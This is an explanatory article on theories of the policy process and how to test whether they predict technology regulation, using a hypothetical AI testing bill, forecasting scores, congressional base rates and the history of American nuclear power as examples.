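# Which Theories of the Policy Process Have Predicted How Technologies Are Regulated

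## What policy process theories are and what they claim

A policy process theory is a general account of how issues reach government and become, or fail to become, policy. Political scientists began studying the subject formally in the 1950s and 1960s. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) attributes this partly to dissatisfaction with the discipline's focus on institutions such as courts and legislatures. Most of the theories in use today appeared between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. Campaigners rely on them more often than they realise. When they speak of a "window of opportunity" for a law, they are using an idea that the political scientist John Kingdon made popular in 1984.

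The choice of theory matters because each one implies a different strategy. Suppose a legislator's staff is drafting a bill that would make developers of advanced AI systems test them for dangerous capabilities before release, and a small advocacy group has two years of funding, too little to try every strategy. If Kingdon is right, the group should finish a workable text, get to know the people who could carry it, and wait for an opportunity whose timing it can't control. If the economist George Stigler is right, the companies that would pay for the testing will shape whatever passes, and the group should look for firms that would gain from the rule. Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, argue that powerful industries lose when public understanding of an issue changes and opponents find new places to challenge them, which suggests spending the money on press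 work and on friendlier committees, courts or states. Sabatier (1991), in *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process*, urged researchers to follow a policy for a decade or more, and on that view two years of effort is only a start.

### Frameworks, theories and models

Scholars use "framework", "theory" and "model" almost interchangeably. Ostrom (2011), in *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, distinguished them by how much each requires its user to assume.

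A framework lists the elements an analyst has to look at and the general relations among them. These elements include the actors, the rules that bind them, what they know and what they stand to gain. A framework also gives analysts a common language for comparing theories. A theory selects the elements that matter for a particular question and adds enough assumptions about how they work to explain a case and predict an outcome. A model makes precise assumptions about a few variables and derives a precise prediction from them.

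Fishing grounds, a shared resource of the kind Ostrom studied, provide an example. Under her framework, an analyst asks who fishes, under what rules and with what information. A theory might add that each fisher weighs private costs against private benefits. A model then specifies that anyone may enter, and that returns rise with the first boats and fall after that. It predicts a race to use up the fish. Field studies and laboratory experiments strongly support that prediction where the users cannot communicate or change the rules.

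If a fishing ground with open entry survives, either the model is wrong about that place or the place did not meet the model's assumptions, and the theory behind the model may need repair. The framework is unaffected, because a list of things to look at does not rule out any result. Two of the best-known accounts of policymaking, multiple streams and advocacy coalitions, have "framework" in their names, and only the hypotheses that researchers attach to them can fail. People still use the terms loosely. The field's standard textbook, *Theories of the Policy Process*, covers both frameworks and theories despite its title.

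### The stages model

For a generation, students learned the policy process as a sequence of steps. Harold Lasswell, one of the founders of the field, listed seven in the 1950s: intelligence gathering, promotion, prescription, sanctions, application, appraisal and termination (Signé 2026, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*). Later textbooks shortened the list to something like agenda setting, formulation, adoption, implementation and evaluation.

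Sabatier argued that scholars should abandon the stages model, largely because it does not explain causes. For example, the model places the AI testing bill in formulation, with adoption next if anything follows. But it includes no factor that would advance, stall or kill the bill, so neither passage next month nor death in committee would be evidence against the model.

Some scholars want to keep the stages. In *Moving Policy Theory Forward*, Howlett and colleagues (2016) argue that the newer theories can supply the causal explanations the stages lack, and that the two work better together than as rivals. Most of the later theories still use the term "agenda setting", which is the name of a stage.

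### Eight theories and their claims

**Punctuated equilibrium.** Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones claim that most policies barely change for years and that a few then change a great deal in a short time. They developed the theory by following eight American issues through the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, tobacco and child abuse. They took the name from evolutionary biology, where it describes species that change little for long periods and then change fast.

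In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) base the explanation on attention. Congress and the president can take up only a few issues at a time, so a government can handle thousands at once only by leaving each to its policy subsystem, the officials, firms, experts and campaigners who regularly deal with it. A subsystem stays in charge while people accept a favourable policy image, meaning how they commonly understand and talk about the policy. When the image becomes unfavourable, outsiders get involved, often through another venue (an institution with authority over the issue, such as a court, a committee or a state). Each newcomer makes it easier for the next to join. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice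 doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and Jones caution that an issue must be high on the agenda for a big change to happen, but that this does not guarantee one.

**Multiple streams.** Kingdon's 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, applied the "garbage can model" of organisations to government. In that model, problems, solutions and decision-makers move separately and meet partly by luck. Kingdon described three streams in government: problems that people want solved; proposals that specialists have worked out; and elections, changes of leadership and the public mood. Policy changes when somebody joins the three during a policy window, a short period in which this is possible. That somebody is usually a policy entrepreneur, a person or group that invests time and resources in getting a proposal adopted.

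Kingdon built the multiple streams framework to explain how issues reach the agenda, the set of issues that officials are seriously attending to. Signé describes later work by Nicole Herweg and colleagues that adds a separate "decision window" to cover whether a proposal then becomes law. The framework is widely used. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 English-language journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022.

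**Focusing events.** A focusing event is a sudden, harmful event, such as a reactor accident, that draws attention to a problem. Kingdon had listed such events among the things that bring problems to officials' notice, and Thomas Birkland built a separate theory around them. *After Disaster* compares the political aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In Birkland's account, a disaster sets off a contest between groups that try to widen the issue and groups that try to contain it. Birkland's later article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), traces differences in what follows to the type of event and to how well the people who work on the problem are organised. Birkland thus claims that attention and mobilisation in the months and years after a disaster depend on conditions that an analyst could look up beforehand. This is a narrower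 claim than the popular belief that a big enough catastrophe produces a law.

Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the **advocacy coalition framework** in the 1980s, largely by studying energy and environmental disputes. They assume that specialists inside a subsystem do most of the policymaking (Sabatier and Weible, *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*). These specialists, who include legislators, agency staff, researchers, companies and campaigners, form coalitions that share basic beliefs and coordinate over years. Core beliefs, such as how far government should intervene in a market, hardly change in a decade. Members do learn from evidence, but mostly about secondary matters, such as which type of permit works best.

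The core of a policy therefore changes only when a different coalition becomes dominant, and Sabatier expected the cause to come mainly from outside the subsystem. For American air pollution policy, he pointed to oil prices and the Republican victories of 1980. In *Theories of the Policy Process*, a review article that shares the textbook's title, Nowlin (2011) notes that newer versions of the framework also include shocks inside the subsystem and negotiated agreements between coalitions as causes of change.

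Stigler's **interest-group theory**, set out in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), treats regulation as something an industry acquires. A few firms with a lot at stake can organise easily, while millions of voters who each stand to lose a few dollars will not bother. Firms therefore tend to get rules that suit them, including rules that keep competitors out.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that who prevails depends on how a policy's costs and benefits are distributed. Where a small group benefits and everybody bears a little of the cost, he expected Stigler's result and called it client politics. Where a small group bears the cost and everybody benefits a little, he expected the law to fail unless a skilled entrepreneur could rouse the public, often with the help of a scandal or crisis. He called this entrepreneurial politics,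 and the AI testing bill looks like a case of it, since a handful of developers would bear the cost. If costs and benefits both fall on small groups, those groups fight over the policy, and if both are spread widely, ordinary majority politics decides.

**Institutional and bargaining theories** start from the rules under which people make decisions. According to Sabatier, the main insight of Ostrom's work is that the same person behaves differently in different decision situations. Decisions at one level also set the rules for the next. A constitution sets the rules for a legislature, whose statutes set the rules for an agency, whose permits directly affect people.

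Bargaining models make this precise enough to calculate. In a well-known one by the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal (1978), a committee makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, which passes if a majority prefers it to the status quo. For example, the strictness of an AI rule might range from 0 (no rule) to 10, with the deciding voter preferring 4 and the committee preferring 10. With no rule in place, the voter is 4 points from their ideal and will accept anything up to 8, so the committee proposes 8. If a mild rule at 3 already exists, the voter is only 1 point away and will accept nothing above 5. The committee's power depends on how much the voter dislikes the status quo, and a modest early law can limit how strict a later one can be. The model assumes that people disagree along only one dimension and that the committee can refuse amendments, a power real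 legislatures often do not grant.

Related work on delegation is about how much a legislature will leave to an agency. Nowlin cites Stéphane Lavertu and David Weimer, who say that theories of this type make falsifiable predictions about how detailed a statute will be. The outcome these theories predict is the content of the rule.

**Diffusion.** Jack Walker asked in 1969 why some American states adopt new programmes earlier than others, and whether they copy one another. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry gave the question its modern form in a 1990 study of state lotteries. For each year, they estimated the chance that a state without a lottery would adopt one, based on its own circumstances and how many of its neighbours already had one. If neighbours' adoptions raise that chance after accounting for the state's own circumstances, the policy is spreading between states.

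It is harder to say why a policy spreads. Nowlin describes a study of antismoking rules in American cities in which Charles Shipan and Craig Volden distinguished four mechanisms: learning from what happened elsewhere, economic competition, imitation of a larger city, and coercion by a higher level of government. Not all of these encouraged adoption, since competition made a city less likely to act when the cities around it had not.

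**Policy feedback.** This theory tries to explain whether a policy survives, grows or disappears after it passes, a stage the other theories mostly leave out. Paul Pierson's article *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) argues that a policy hands out money, jobs and information, and so creates groups with a reason to defend or attack it. A pension programme, for example, produces pensioners who vote. Pierson used this to explain why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher found welfare programmes so hard to cut. By the same reasoning, an AI testing law that created a trade of professional testers would have supporters by its second or third year, while a law that only imposed costs would have opponents and few supporters.

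### Which theory answers which question

| Theory | Question it tries to answer | Outcome to check |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuated equilibrium | Will policy change at all, and by how much? | The size of changes in budgets, statutes and rules over decades |
| Multiple streams | When will an issue get serious attention? | Whether and when it reaches the agenda |
| Focusing events | What does an accident do? | Hearings, group activity and proposals after the event |
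| Advocacy coalition framework | Which side prevails over a decade or more? | Whose core beliefs the policy matches |
| Interest-group theories | Does the organised industry win? | Who pays and who gains under the adopted rule |
| Institutional and bargaining theories | What will the rule say? | The adopted text, set against the status quo and the negotiators' positions |
| Diffusion | Will other governments copy the rule? | The order and timing of adoptions |
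| Policy feedback | Will the rule last? | Survival, expansion or repeal |

Most of these theories can be true together. A state may copy a law from its neighbour, a committee chair may change the text, and the law may then last because testers depend on it. The theories conflict in a few places. Sabatier expected coalitions and their core beliefs to stay stable for a decade or more until something external changed them, whereas Baumgartner and Jones think a new policy image can quickly overturn a settled arrangement, sometimes after a run of minor events. Sabatier also thought Kingdon had portrayed policy analysts as too apolitical, which matters to a group deciding whether to hire researchers or lobbyists. These conflicts are useful for testing the theories because one outcome cannot easily fit both sides.

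### The technologies

Five technologies serve as test cases. The US government promoted civilian nuclear power in the 1950s, but the industry received no new reactor orders for about three decades after 1978. American regulators decided in 1986 to regulate genetically modified crops under existing statutes, while the European Community passed a separate approval law in 1990. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an encryption chip that would have let government agencies decrypt private calls. It abandoned the proposal within a few years and had loosened export controls on strong encryption by 2000. American states passed a rush of drone laws from 2013, many of them about police surveillance, while the federal aviation regulator kept its authority over the airspace. The European Union adopted a general AI law in 2024 and several American states have passed narrower ones, but much of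 AI regulation is still undecided, so forecasters can record predictions in advance.

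## How to tell a prediction from an explanation made afterwards

Suppose the AI testing bill becomes law eight months after an accident involving an AI system. Someone who relies on Kingdon will say that the accident opened a policy window. Others will credit a change in the policy image of AI (Baumgartner and Jones), a shock from outside the subsystem (Sabatier), or large developers who wanted a rule that small rivals couldn't afford (Stigler). All four explanations fit. If the bill had died in committee, the same people could have said that the window closed early, the old image survived, the dominant coalition kept its beliefs, or the large developers blocked a rule that would have raised their costs. Theories that can explain either result don't help an advocacy group that has to spend its money before the result is known.

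In his 2000 essay *Clear Enough to Be Wrong?*, Sabatier held that a theory should be clear enough to be shown wrong. Most claims about policy need some rewriting before they meet this standard.

### Writing a claim that can fail

Campaigners often say that a serious AI accident will open a window for legislation. Almost anything could count as confirmation, even a single hearing in any country in any year. A testable version needs a specific outcome, place and deadline. For example, campaigners could predict that if an AI system causes ten or more deaths in one incident in the United States before 2029, Congress will pass a law within 24 months requiring developers to test models before release.

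The forecaster should then write down what would refute the claim, which here is 24 months without such a law. They should also rule out near misses in advance, such as an executive order, a voluntary agreement or a state law, because they will be tempted to count them afterwards. They also have to say who decides whether the AI system caused the deaths, for example a court or federal accident investigators.

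To count as a prediction, a claim must be on record before the outcome or be tested out of sample, meaning on cases that its author did not use to build the theory or fit the model. These cases can be past events. Kingdon studied American health and transport policy up to the 1980s (Cairney and Jones, 2016, *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*), so the drone laws of 2013 can test his theory. The Fukushima accident of 2011 can test Baumgartner and Jones's theory, but American nuclear policy before 1990 can't, because it is one of the eight issues they used to develop the theory.

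In tests on past events, a researcher who knows that a law passed may call the months before it a "window" only because it passed. The best protection against this is to have someone who doesn't know the outcome judge the conditions, using only documents written before the outcome.

The last step is to compare the prediction with the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in comparable cases. Congress passes only a few of every hundred bills introduced, so a forecaster who predicts "no" for every bill will be right more than nine times in ten without understanding policy. A theory has to do better by picking out some of the bills that pass. The base rate may differ between accidents in all industries and accidents in software, so the forecaster should choose the comparable cases before counting.

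### The four verdicts

Each verdict applies to one claim. A theory that makes several claims can receive several verdicts.

A claim counts as a **prediction** if its author stated it before the outcome or tested it on cases not used to build it, if some possible outcome would have contradicted it, and if it matched events better than the base rate did. The model of open-access fishing that Ostrom discussed qualifies. In the laboratory, people who could not communicate overused the resource, as the model predicted, and people who could communicate overused it much less, so the result depended on the condition that the model specifies.

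A claim was **mispredicted** if it met the same requirements of date and risk, but the outcome contradicted it or it did no better than the base rate. Doing no better counts as failure because the point of the theory was that some condition makes a difference. Stigler's theory of 1971 implies that an organised industry will hold on to a rule that keeps competitors out. American trucking companies had such a rule, since a federal commission decided who could enter the business. In 1980 Congress opened trucking to competition, although the industry's association and the main drivers' union both fought the change. Stigler's defenders can reply that industries *usually* win, which one law can't contradict but a count of many cases could.

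A claim counts as **explained afterwards** if it fits the facts but its author applied it only once the outcome was known. Howlett, McConnell and Perl (2015), in *Weaving the Fabric of Public Policies*, combined Kingdon's streams with the stages model and illustrated the result with Britain's poll tax of 1989 to 1993. Their account of the tax may well be correct, but it is weak evidence for the new framework because they knew the outcome when they chose the example.

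A claim **cannot fail as stated** if no outcome would contradict it. For example, "policy changes when a window opens" cannot fail if the speaker recognises windows only by the changes that follow, because the speaker will then infer a window whenever policy changes and no window whenever it doesn't. The author can fix the wording by defining a window in a way that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as the first six months of a new government.

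### Scoring forecasts that are probabilities

Careful people would usually give a probability that an accident will produce a law, and a single outcome rarely refutes a probability. The Brier score therefore measures many forecasts together. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

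Here is an invented example. Twelve countries suffer similar industrial accidents, and within two years three of them tighten the relevant law. Four forecasters had made predictions beforehand:

| Forecast | Sum of squared gaps | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for every country | 3 × 0.75² + 9 × 0.25² = 2.25 | 0.19 |
| 0% for every country | 3 × 1² = 3.00 | 0.25 |
| 80% for every country ("an accident brings change") | 3 × 0.2² + 9 × 0.8² = 5.88 | 0.49 |
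| 70% for four countries, 10% for the other eight | 3 × 0.3² + 0.7² + 8 × 0.1² = 0.84 | 0.07 |

The forecaster who expected accidents to bring change scored much worse than the one who expected no change anywhere. The forecaster with the best score had a conditional theory, perhaps that countries tighten the law when their regulator already has a draft rule. Four countries had a draft, and all three countries that tightened the law were among them. If drafts made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 55.

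A conditional theory can also do worse than the base rate. If only one of the four countries with a draft had acted, along with two of the other eight, the same forecast would have scored 0.27. And if the forecaster had noticed the importance of draft rules by studying these twelve outcomes, the score of 0.07 would be very little evidence for the idea, which would need to be tested on the next twelve accidents. The 25% base rate is slightly generous for a similar reason, since it comes from the outcomes themselves. A forecaster working from earlier accidents might have said 10% and scored 0.21.

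### How researchers have tested the theories

Most published work on these theories does not come close to following this procedure. Michael Jones and colleagues, in *A River Runs Through It* (2016), reviewed 311 articles from 2000 to 2013 that applied the multiple streams framework. None could have tested the framework's general hypotheses, because scholars did not write any until 2015, according to Zohlnhöfer and Herweg in *Alive and Kicking at 40* (2024). Until then, researchers could test only the hypotheses they made up for their own cases.

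DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 whose abstracts said they applied, tested or examined the multiple streams framework, about one in ten of the 3,459 that cited it. Of the 334, 78% used the framework to explain a case or topic, and 22% used it together with other theories. These figures do not measure how many articles tested a hypothesis, since an article could qualify by using the framework to tell the story of one reform. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg report that the vast majority of empirical applications are case studies, and they warn their colleagues about story-telling and confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only evidence that supports what one already believes.

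Researchers did not use the terms consistently either. Jones and colleagues observed that analysts shared a vocabulary but "do not all share the same definition of concepts". If one author counts an election as a window and another counts any moment when a minister shows interest, their findings can't be combined to test the framework. Cairney and Jones closely examined 41 articles, most of them from a list compiled by Nikolaos Zahariadis, who gave the framework its name. Even in this favourable sample, few articles connected their case to wider policy theory in any depth, and some showed an incomplete grasp of Kingdon's own concepts. Cairney and Jones put this down to how easy the framework is to use. A researcher can read one book, or a couple of chapters, and publish a case study without a codebook or a hypothesis.

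Work on advocacy coalitions has more structure. *There and Back Again* (Pierce, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) catalogued 161 applications of the advocacy coalition framework from 2007 to 2014. A companion review, *Policy Change* (2017), divided the 67 articles that dealt with changes in policy into 148 policy processes. According to the study notes in Knowt's *Policy Change*, 131 of the 148 ended in change and 17, or 11%, did not. The definitions were loose here too. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith linked major changes mainly to outside events and minor ones mainly to learning, but researchers specified whether a change was major or minor in only 48 of the 131 cases.

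### Why cases of no change matter

Choosing cases because of how they ended is known as selection on the outcome. In the invented example, a historian who writes only about the three new laws will find an accident before each and may conclude that accidents produce laws. Including the other nine countries cuts the share of accidents followed by a new law from three in three to three in twelve. Testing whether accidents matter also requires countries that had none. Suppose there were forty of these, and ten tightened the same law in the same two years. The rate is 25% in both groups, so the accidents made no difference.

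Studying only cases in which policy changed can still test whether some condition is *necessary* for change, because a single change without the condition refutes the claim. Under the advocacy coalition framework, a major change requires an outside event, an internal event, learning, a negotiated agreement, or some mixture of them, unless a higher level of government imposes it. In 8 of the 131 changes the researchers identified none of these. They may simply not have looked, and the list is so broad that it would be surprising to find a decade in which nothing on it occurred.

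Whether a condition makes change more *likely* is what an advocacy group usually wants to know, and for that the 17 cases of no change are essential. Knowt's counts allow a rough comparison:

| Condition that researchers reported | Among 131 changes | Among 17 cases of no change |
|---|---|---|
| Outside event | 78 (60%) | 10 (59%) |
| Learning | 73 (56%) | 7 (41%) |
| Negotiated agreement | 41 (31%) | 2 (12%) |
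| Dominant coalition confirmed in its beliefs | 32 (24%) | 10 (59%) |

Researchers named outside events more often than any other item on the framework's list, but these events were about as common where policy stayed the same as where it changed. Seventeen cases are too few to settle the matter, and they weren't picked at random. The gap in the last row is larger, but a researcher trying to explain why nothing happened has a reason to look for coalitions that refused to give way. Still, the comparison shows that the 78 changes with an outside event can establish little by themselves.

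Larger samples don't solve the problem if they contain only policy changes. Fullerton, Heikkila and colleagues, in *The Antecedents and Evolution of Policy Change*, complain that most studies describe one change and confirm one of the framework's pathways. They examined 76 changes to oil and gas policy in Colorado between 2007 and 2021 and found other causes, including efforts to reduce conflict and the after-effects of earlier decisions. This is a clear improvement on a single case, but the sample excludes proposals that failed, so the study can't show whether the same conditions were also present when proposals failed.

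### The defence that theories explain rather than predict

Many scholars would object that forecasting is the wrong test. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg see the ability to explain whole policy processes as a strength of multiple streams, and Cairney and Jones acknowledge that some readers value Kingdon's work for its flexibility, or even as a work of art. The philosopher Michael Scriven made a better argument in 1959, using the example of paresis, a form of brain damage that develops only in people with untreated syphilis. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by the syphilis but could not have predicted it, because most people with untreated syphilis never develop it.

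This is a good argument against demanding that a theory predict every case correctly, but the theory still has to be tested by comparing how often the outcome occurs with and without the supposed cause. The medical explanation is convincing because doctors find paresis only in people who have had syphilis, so the rate is higher among them than among everyone else. Doctors could have found otherwise. In the advocacy coalition studies, policy change occurred at about the same rate with outside events as without them.

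A researcher can also test an explanation of a single past case without forecasting. If an accident caused a vote, for example, the committee should not have scheduled the vote before the accident. A researcher who states this before opening the committee's records is testing the explanation, even decades later. Case studies that use multiple streams theory often trace events step by step in this way, and those that specify beforehand which records would prove them wrong deserve more weight.

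A probabilistic theory can be tested over many cases if its claims come with a number or a comparison group. The main hypothesis that Zohlnhöfer and Herweg quote holds only that agenda change "becomes more likely" under certain conditions. The theories can therefore also be defended on the ground that one failure refutes nothing. Suppose somebody claims instead that 30% of serious accidents lead to a new law within two years. One accident without a law would hardly weaken this claim, but twenty in a row would be strong evidence against it, because a true rate of 30% would produce that result less than once in a thousand tries. The same twenty accidents could not refute a claim that a law is "more likely" after an accident, with no number or comparison group.

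Some political scientists already accept the harder standard. Howlett and colleagues write that frameworks must produce expectations that could prove false. Researchers have also ranked rival models of EU bargaining by how accurately each predicted the final decisions.

### How well experts forecast

Experts' forecasting records suggest that theories are not a reliable guide to events. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting and checking more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average, these experts did no better than well-read people from outside the specialty, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Experts who interpreted everything through one big idea did worse than those who drew on several, so campaigners have reason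 to be wary of relying on a single theory.

Tetlock's later results were more encouraging. In a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, volunteers answered forecasting questions that had exact outcomes and deadlines, and received Brier scores for their accuracy. A small group stayed well ahead of the others year after year. About an hour of training, including how to use base rates, improved accuracy by roughly 10%.

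Social scientists have since taken a similar test in their own fields. In *Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative asked teams of researchers to predict American trends over twelve months, including political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. The first round drew 86 teams and the second 120. Although the researchers had past data for each trend, on average they were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had studied the topic, and if they used simple models and past data. None of the questions was about whether a law would pass, so this is indirect evidence about policy theories, but it suggests that such a theory should have to predict more accurately than a trend line as well as a base rate.

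Forecasts about AI policy are harder because they often depend on how fast the technology improves. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists put the chance at 8.6%, and people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments put it at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. A group that plans its campaign around what AI will be able to do in two years can expect errors of this size in its plan, even if its theory of politics is sound.

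## Will policy change at all? Long stability and sudden shifts

### How often a bill becomes law

Even a forecaster who knows nothing about AI can predict that the AI testing bill will probably die in committee. According to USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* (2026), members of the current Congress had introduced 17,500 bills by 2 December 2026, and 149 of them (0.9%) had become law. Another 87% went to a committee and never left it. The 149 include any ceremonial laws, such as those that rename a federal building. DeSilver (2026) separates these from substantial laws in *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive*, and reports that by mid-October this Congress had passed fewer laws of both kinds than all but one of its predecessors over four decades had by the same point.

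A measure's odds of passing Congress have fallen mainly because members introduce more measures. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* lists 10,964 measures introduced in the Congress of 2009–10, of which 311 passed (2.8%). In 2023–24, members introduced 19,315 and passed 275 (1.4%).

These rates are for bills, and a proposal can become law even when the bill named after it doesn't. Members often introduce the same text in both chambers, and at most one copy becomes law. They also move text from one bill to another. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, a nuclear licensing law, as part of a bill on grants for fire departments, so the separate Senate bill called the ADVANCE Act counts as a failure. Baumgartner's later study of 98 issues that lobbyists worked on in Washington is a fairer comparison for a proposal, and there too the existing policy survived in most cases.

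### What statistical models add

A model can identify which bills are more likely to become law without any theory of the policy process. In *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, Nay (2016) forecast whether 68,863 bills introduced between 2001 and 2015 would become law; about 4% did. For each Congress he trained the model only on earlier ones, so every forecast was out of sample. He compared how well a bill's wording predicted enactment with how well its context did, such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party and how long the sponsor had served. The baseline was the past rate of enactment in the chamber where the bill began.

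| Information used | Brier score at introduction | Brier score with the latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Past rate only | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Wording only | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| Context only | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Wording and context | 0.029 | 0.021 |

All the error scores are low because few bills pass, so the improvement over simply predicting the past passage rate matters more than the score. At introduction, the full model reduced the error by about 17%, while the bill's wording alone did not reduce it. With the latest version of each bill, the reduction was 40%, partly because 87% of bills never get a second version and a revised text is a sign that somebody is working to advance the bill.

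Nay's model gave the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, a 23% chance of being enacted when the bill was introduced and a 60% chance at the end. But the bill was introduced as a short measure on housing taxes for members of the armed forces, and senators later replaced its contents with the 906-page health law. The 23% forecast was therefore tied only to the bill number, and nobody could have used it to judge the prospects of health reform.

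The legislature considering an AI bill predicts whether the bill will pass better than its text does. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts on 99 AI bills, of which 38 passed. Each method's score was the average of its success rate on the bills that passed and its success rate on those that failed, so answering "no" every time earns 0.5. A rule that looked only at whether a bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86. A language model that read the bill scored 0.80, or 0.89 when also given events from before the decision. A version with several AI agents reached 0.96, but its models had been trained after the dates of 64% of the bills, so their training data may have included the outcomes.

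State legislatures pass far more legislation than Congress. *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) reports that more than 100,000 state bills are proposed each year and that over 30% pass on average. Many of these are routine, so an AI testing bill won't have a 30% chance, but the gap with Congress is large enough that a group with two years of funding should at least consider starting in a state. The paper's predictions of which bills would reach the floor were on average 18% more accurate than a baseline for each state.

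A theory of policy change should therefore tell a campaigner something that the legislature's record and the sponsor's party do not.

### How a settled policy breaks down

Punctuated equilibrium theory deals most directly with whether policy will change, and it starts from the subsystem. Baumgartner and colleagues call a subsystem dominated by one interest a policy monopoly. A policy monopoly has an institution in charge and a simple, attractive image that ties the policy to something most people value, such as progress or national strength. Outsiders who accept the image have no reason to interfere.

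A policy monopoly absorbs pressure for change. A complaint leads to a small concession, or one group's gains provoke its rivals to organise, and policy stays close to where it was. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones call this negative feedback and compare it to a thermostat, which turns up the heat as a room cools.

It can fail when people shift their attention to another side of the issue. Most policies have several aspects, and people tend to focus on one at a time. A voter who values both cheap electricity and safety may support reactors when the news is about electricity and oppose them when it is about leaks, even though the voter's values haven't changed. Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson (2011), in *Comparative Studies of Policy Dynamics*, give the example of the 2008 financial crisis, when President George W. Bush, a self-described free-marketeer,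 proposed that the government buy into banks. They attribute the shift to new information, since neither party had campaigned on bank bailouts.

Critics then need an institution that will act on the new image. If Congress refuses, a court or a state may act instead. American cigarette companies lost in the 1990s after Mississippi's attorney general developed a new legal theory and other states copied it. Positive feedback can then begin, with each change making the next more likely. Politicians who had ignored the issue join in and usually want to change the existing policy.

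Finally, the newcomers create agencies and rules that protect the new settlement after public attention moves elsewhere. Moving to another venue can also backfire. Immigrants' rights groups in Europe won cases in national courts, but their opponents then went to the European Union and weakened those victories.

### American nuclear power from 1946 to 1978

Baumgartner and Jones used civilian nuclear power as their main example. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, which came to both promote and regulate the industry, and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which handled nearly all legislation on it. A 1954 law let private companies own reactors, and another in 1957 limited what they would have to pay after an accident. The public associated nuclear power with "atoms for peace" and electricity too cheap to meter.

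To follow the change, they collected several long records. They classified magazine article titles by asking, in effect, whether an industry leader would have been pleased to see them. They counted congressional hearings and noted which committees held them and how critical the hearings were. They also tracked the commission's regulations and electricity companies' orders for reactors.

Coverage in the 1950s was mostly favourable. By about 1970 critical titles outnumbered favourable ones, and committees other than the Joint Committee were holding hearings on safety and the environment. In 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the commission to weigh environmental harm when licensing reactors, and regulations multiplied. Congress split the commission in 1974, giving responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and abolished the Joint Committee in 1977. In 1976 California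 barred new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of the waste.

Orders for new reactors fell last. Companies ordered 41 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and none after 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. The Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979, after orders had stopped, so it can't have caused the collapse.

The order of events supports Baumgartner and Jones, since the image and the venues changed before the industry declined. But economic conditions changed at the same time. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than companies had planned for, and high interest rates made any large plant expensive to build. Companies also cancelled coal plants, though coal had no comparable loss of reputation. The shift in image and venue therefore explains the new rules better than it explains the lack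 of new plant orders. Baumgartner and Jones developed the theory from this history, so the verdict is **explained afterwards**.

### The distribution of budget changes

The theory's most testable claim is that in any year most policies should hardly change, few should change moderately, and a surprising number should change enormously. This follows if subsystems absorb pressure until attention shifts. Budgets are good for checking the claim because they give a figure for every programme every year.

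The usual measure is kurtosis, which is high when a set of numbers combines many values near the average with a few extreme ones. To calculate it, take each value's distance from the average and raise it to the fourth power. Average the results, then divide by the square of the average squared distance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Suppose two governments each run 20 programmes. In each row of this invented example, half the changes are increases and half are cuts:

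| Size of this year's change | Programmes in government A | Programmes in government B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18 |
| 2% | 6 | 0 |
| 4% | 8 | 0 |
| 8% | 4 | 0 |
| 14% | 2 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 2 |

The average change is zero in both governments and the average squared change is 40 in both, so the usual measure of spread is the same for each. The average fourth power of the changes is 4,768 in A and 16,000 in B. Dividing by 40², or 1,600, gives a kurtosis of 3.0 for A and 10 for B. Government A adjusts all its programmes a little as conditions change, while Government B leaves nearly everything alone and overhauls two programmes, which is the pattern Baumgartner and Jones expect.

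The main rival in the 1960s was incrementalism, the view that officials start from last year's budget and adjust it slightly. Its models treated unexplained variation as a bell curve and occasional large jumps as special cases. Baumgartner and colleagues tested both views on inflation-adjusted changes in 60 categories of American federal spending from 1947 to 2003. Compared with a bell curve, the distribution had a taller central peak, fewer moderate changes and far more huge ones. The bell curve fitted badly even when they left out the most extreme 5% of changes to fit it.

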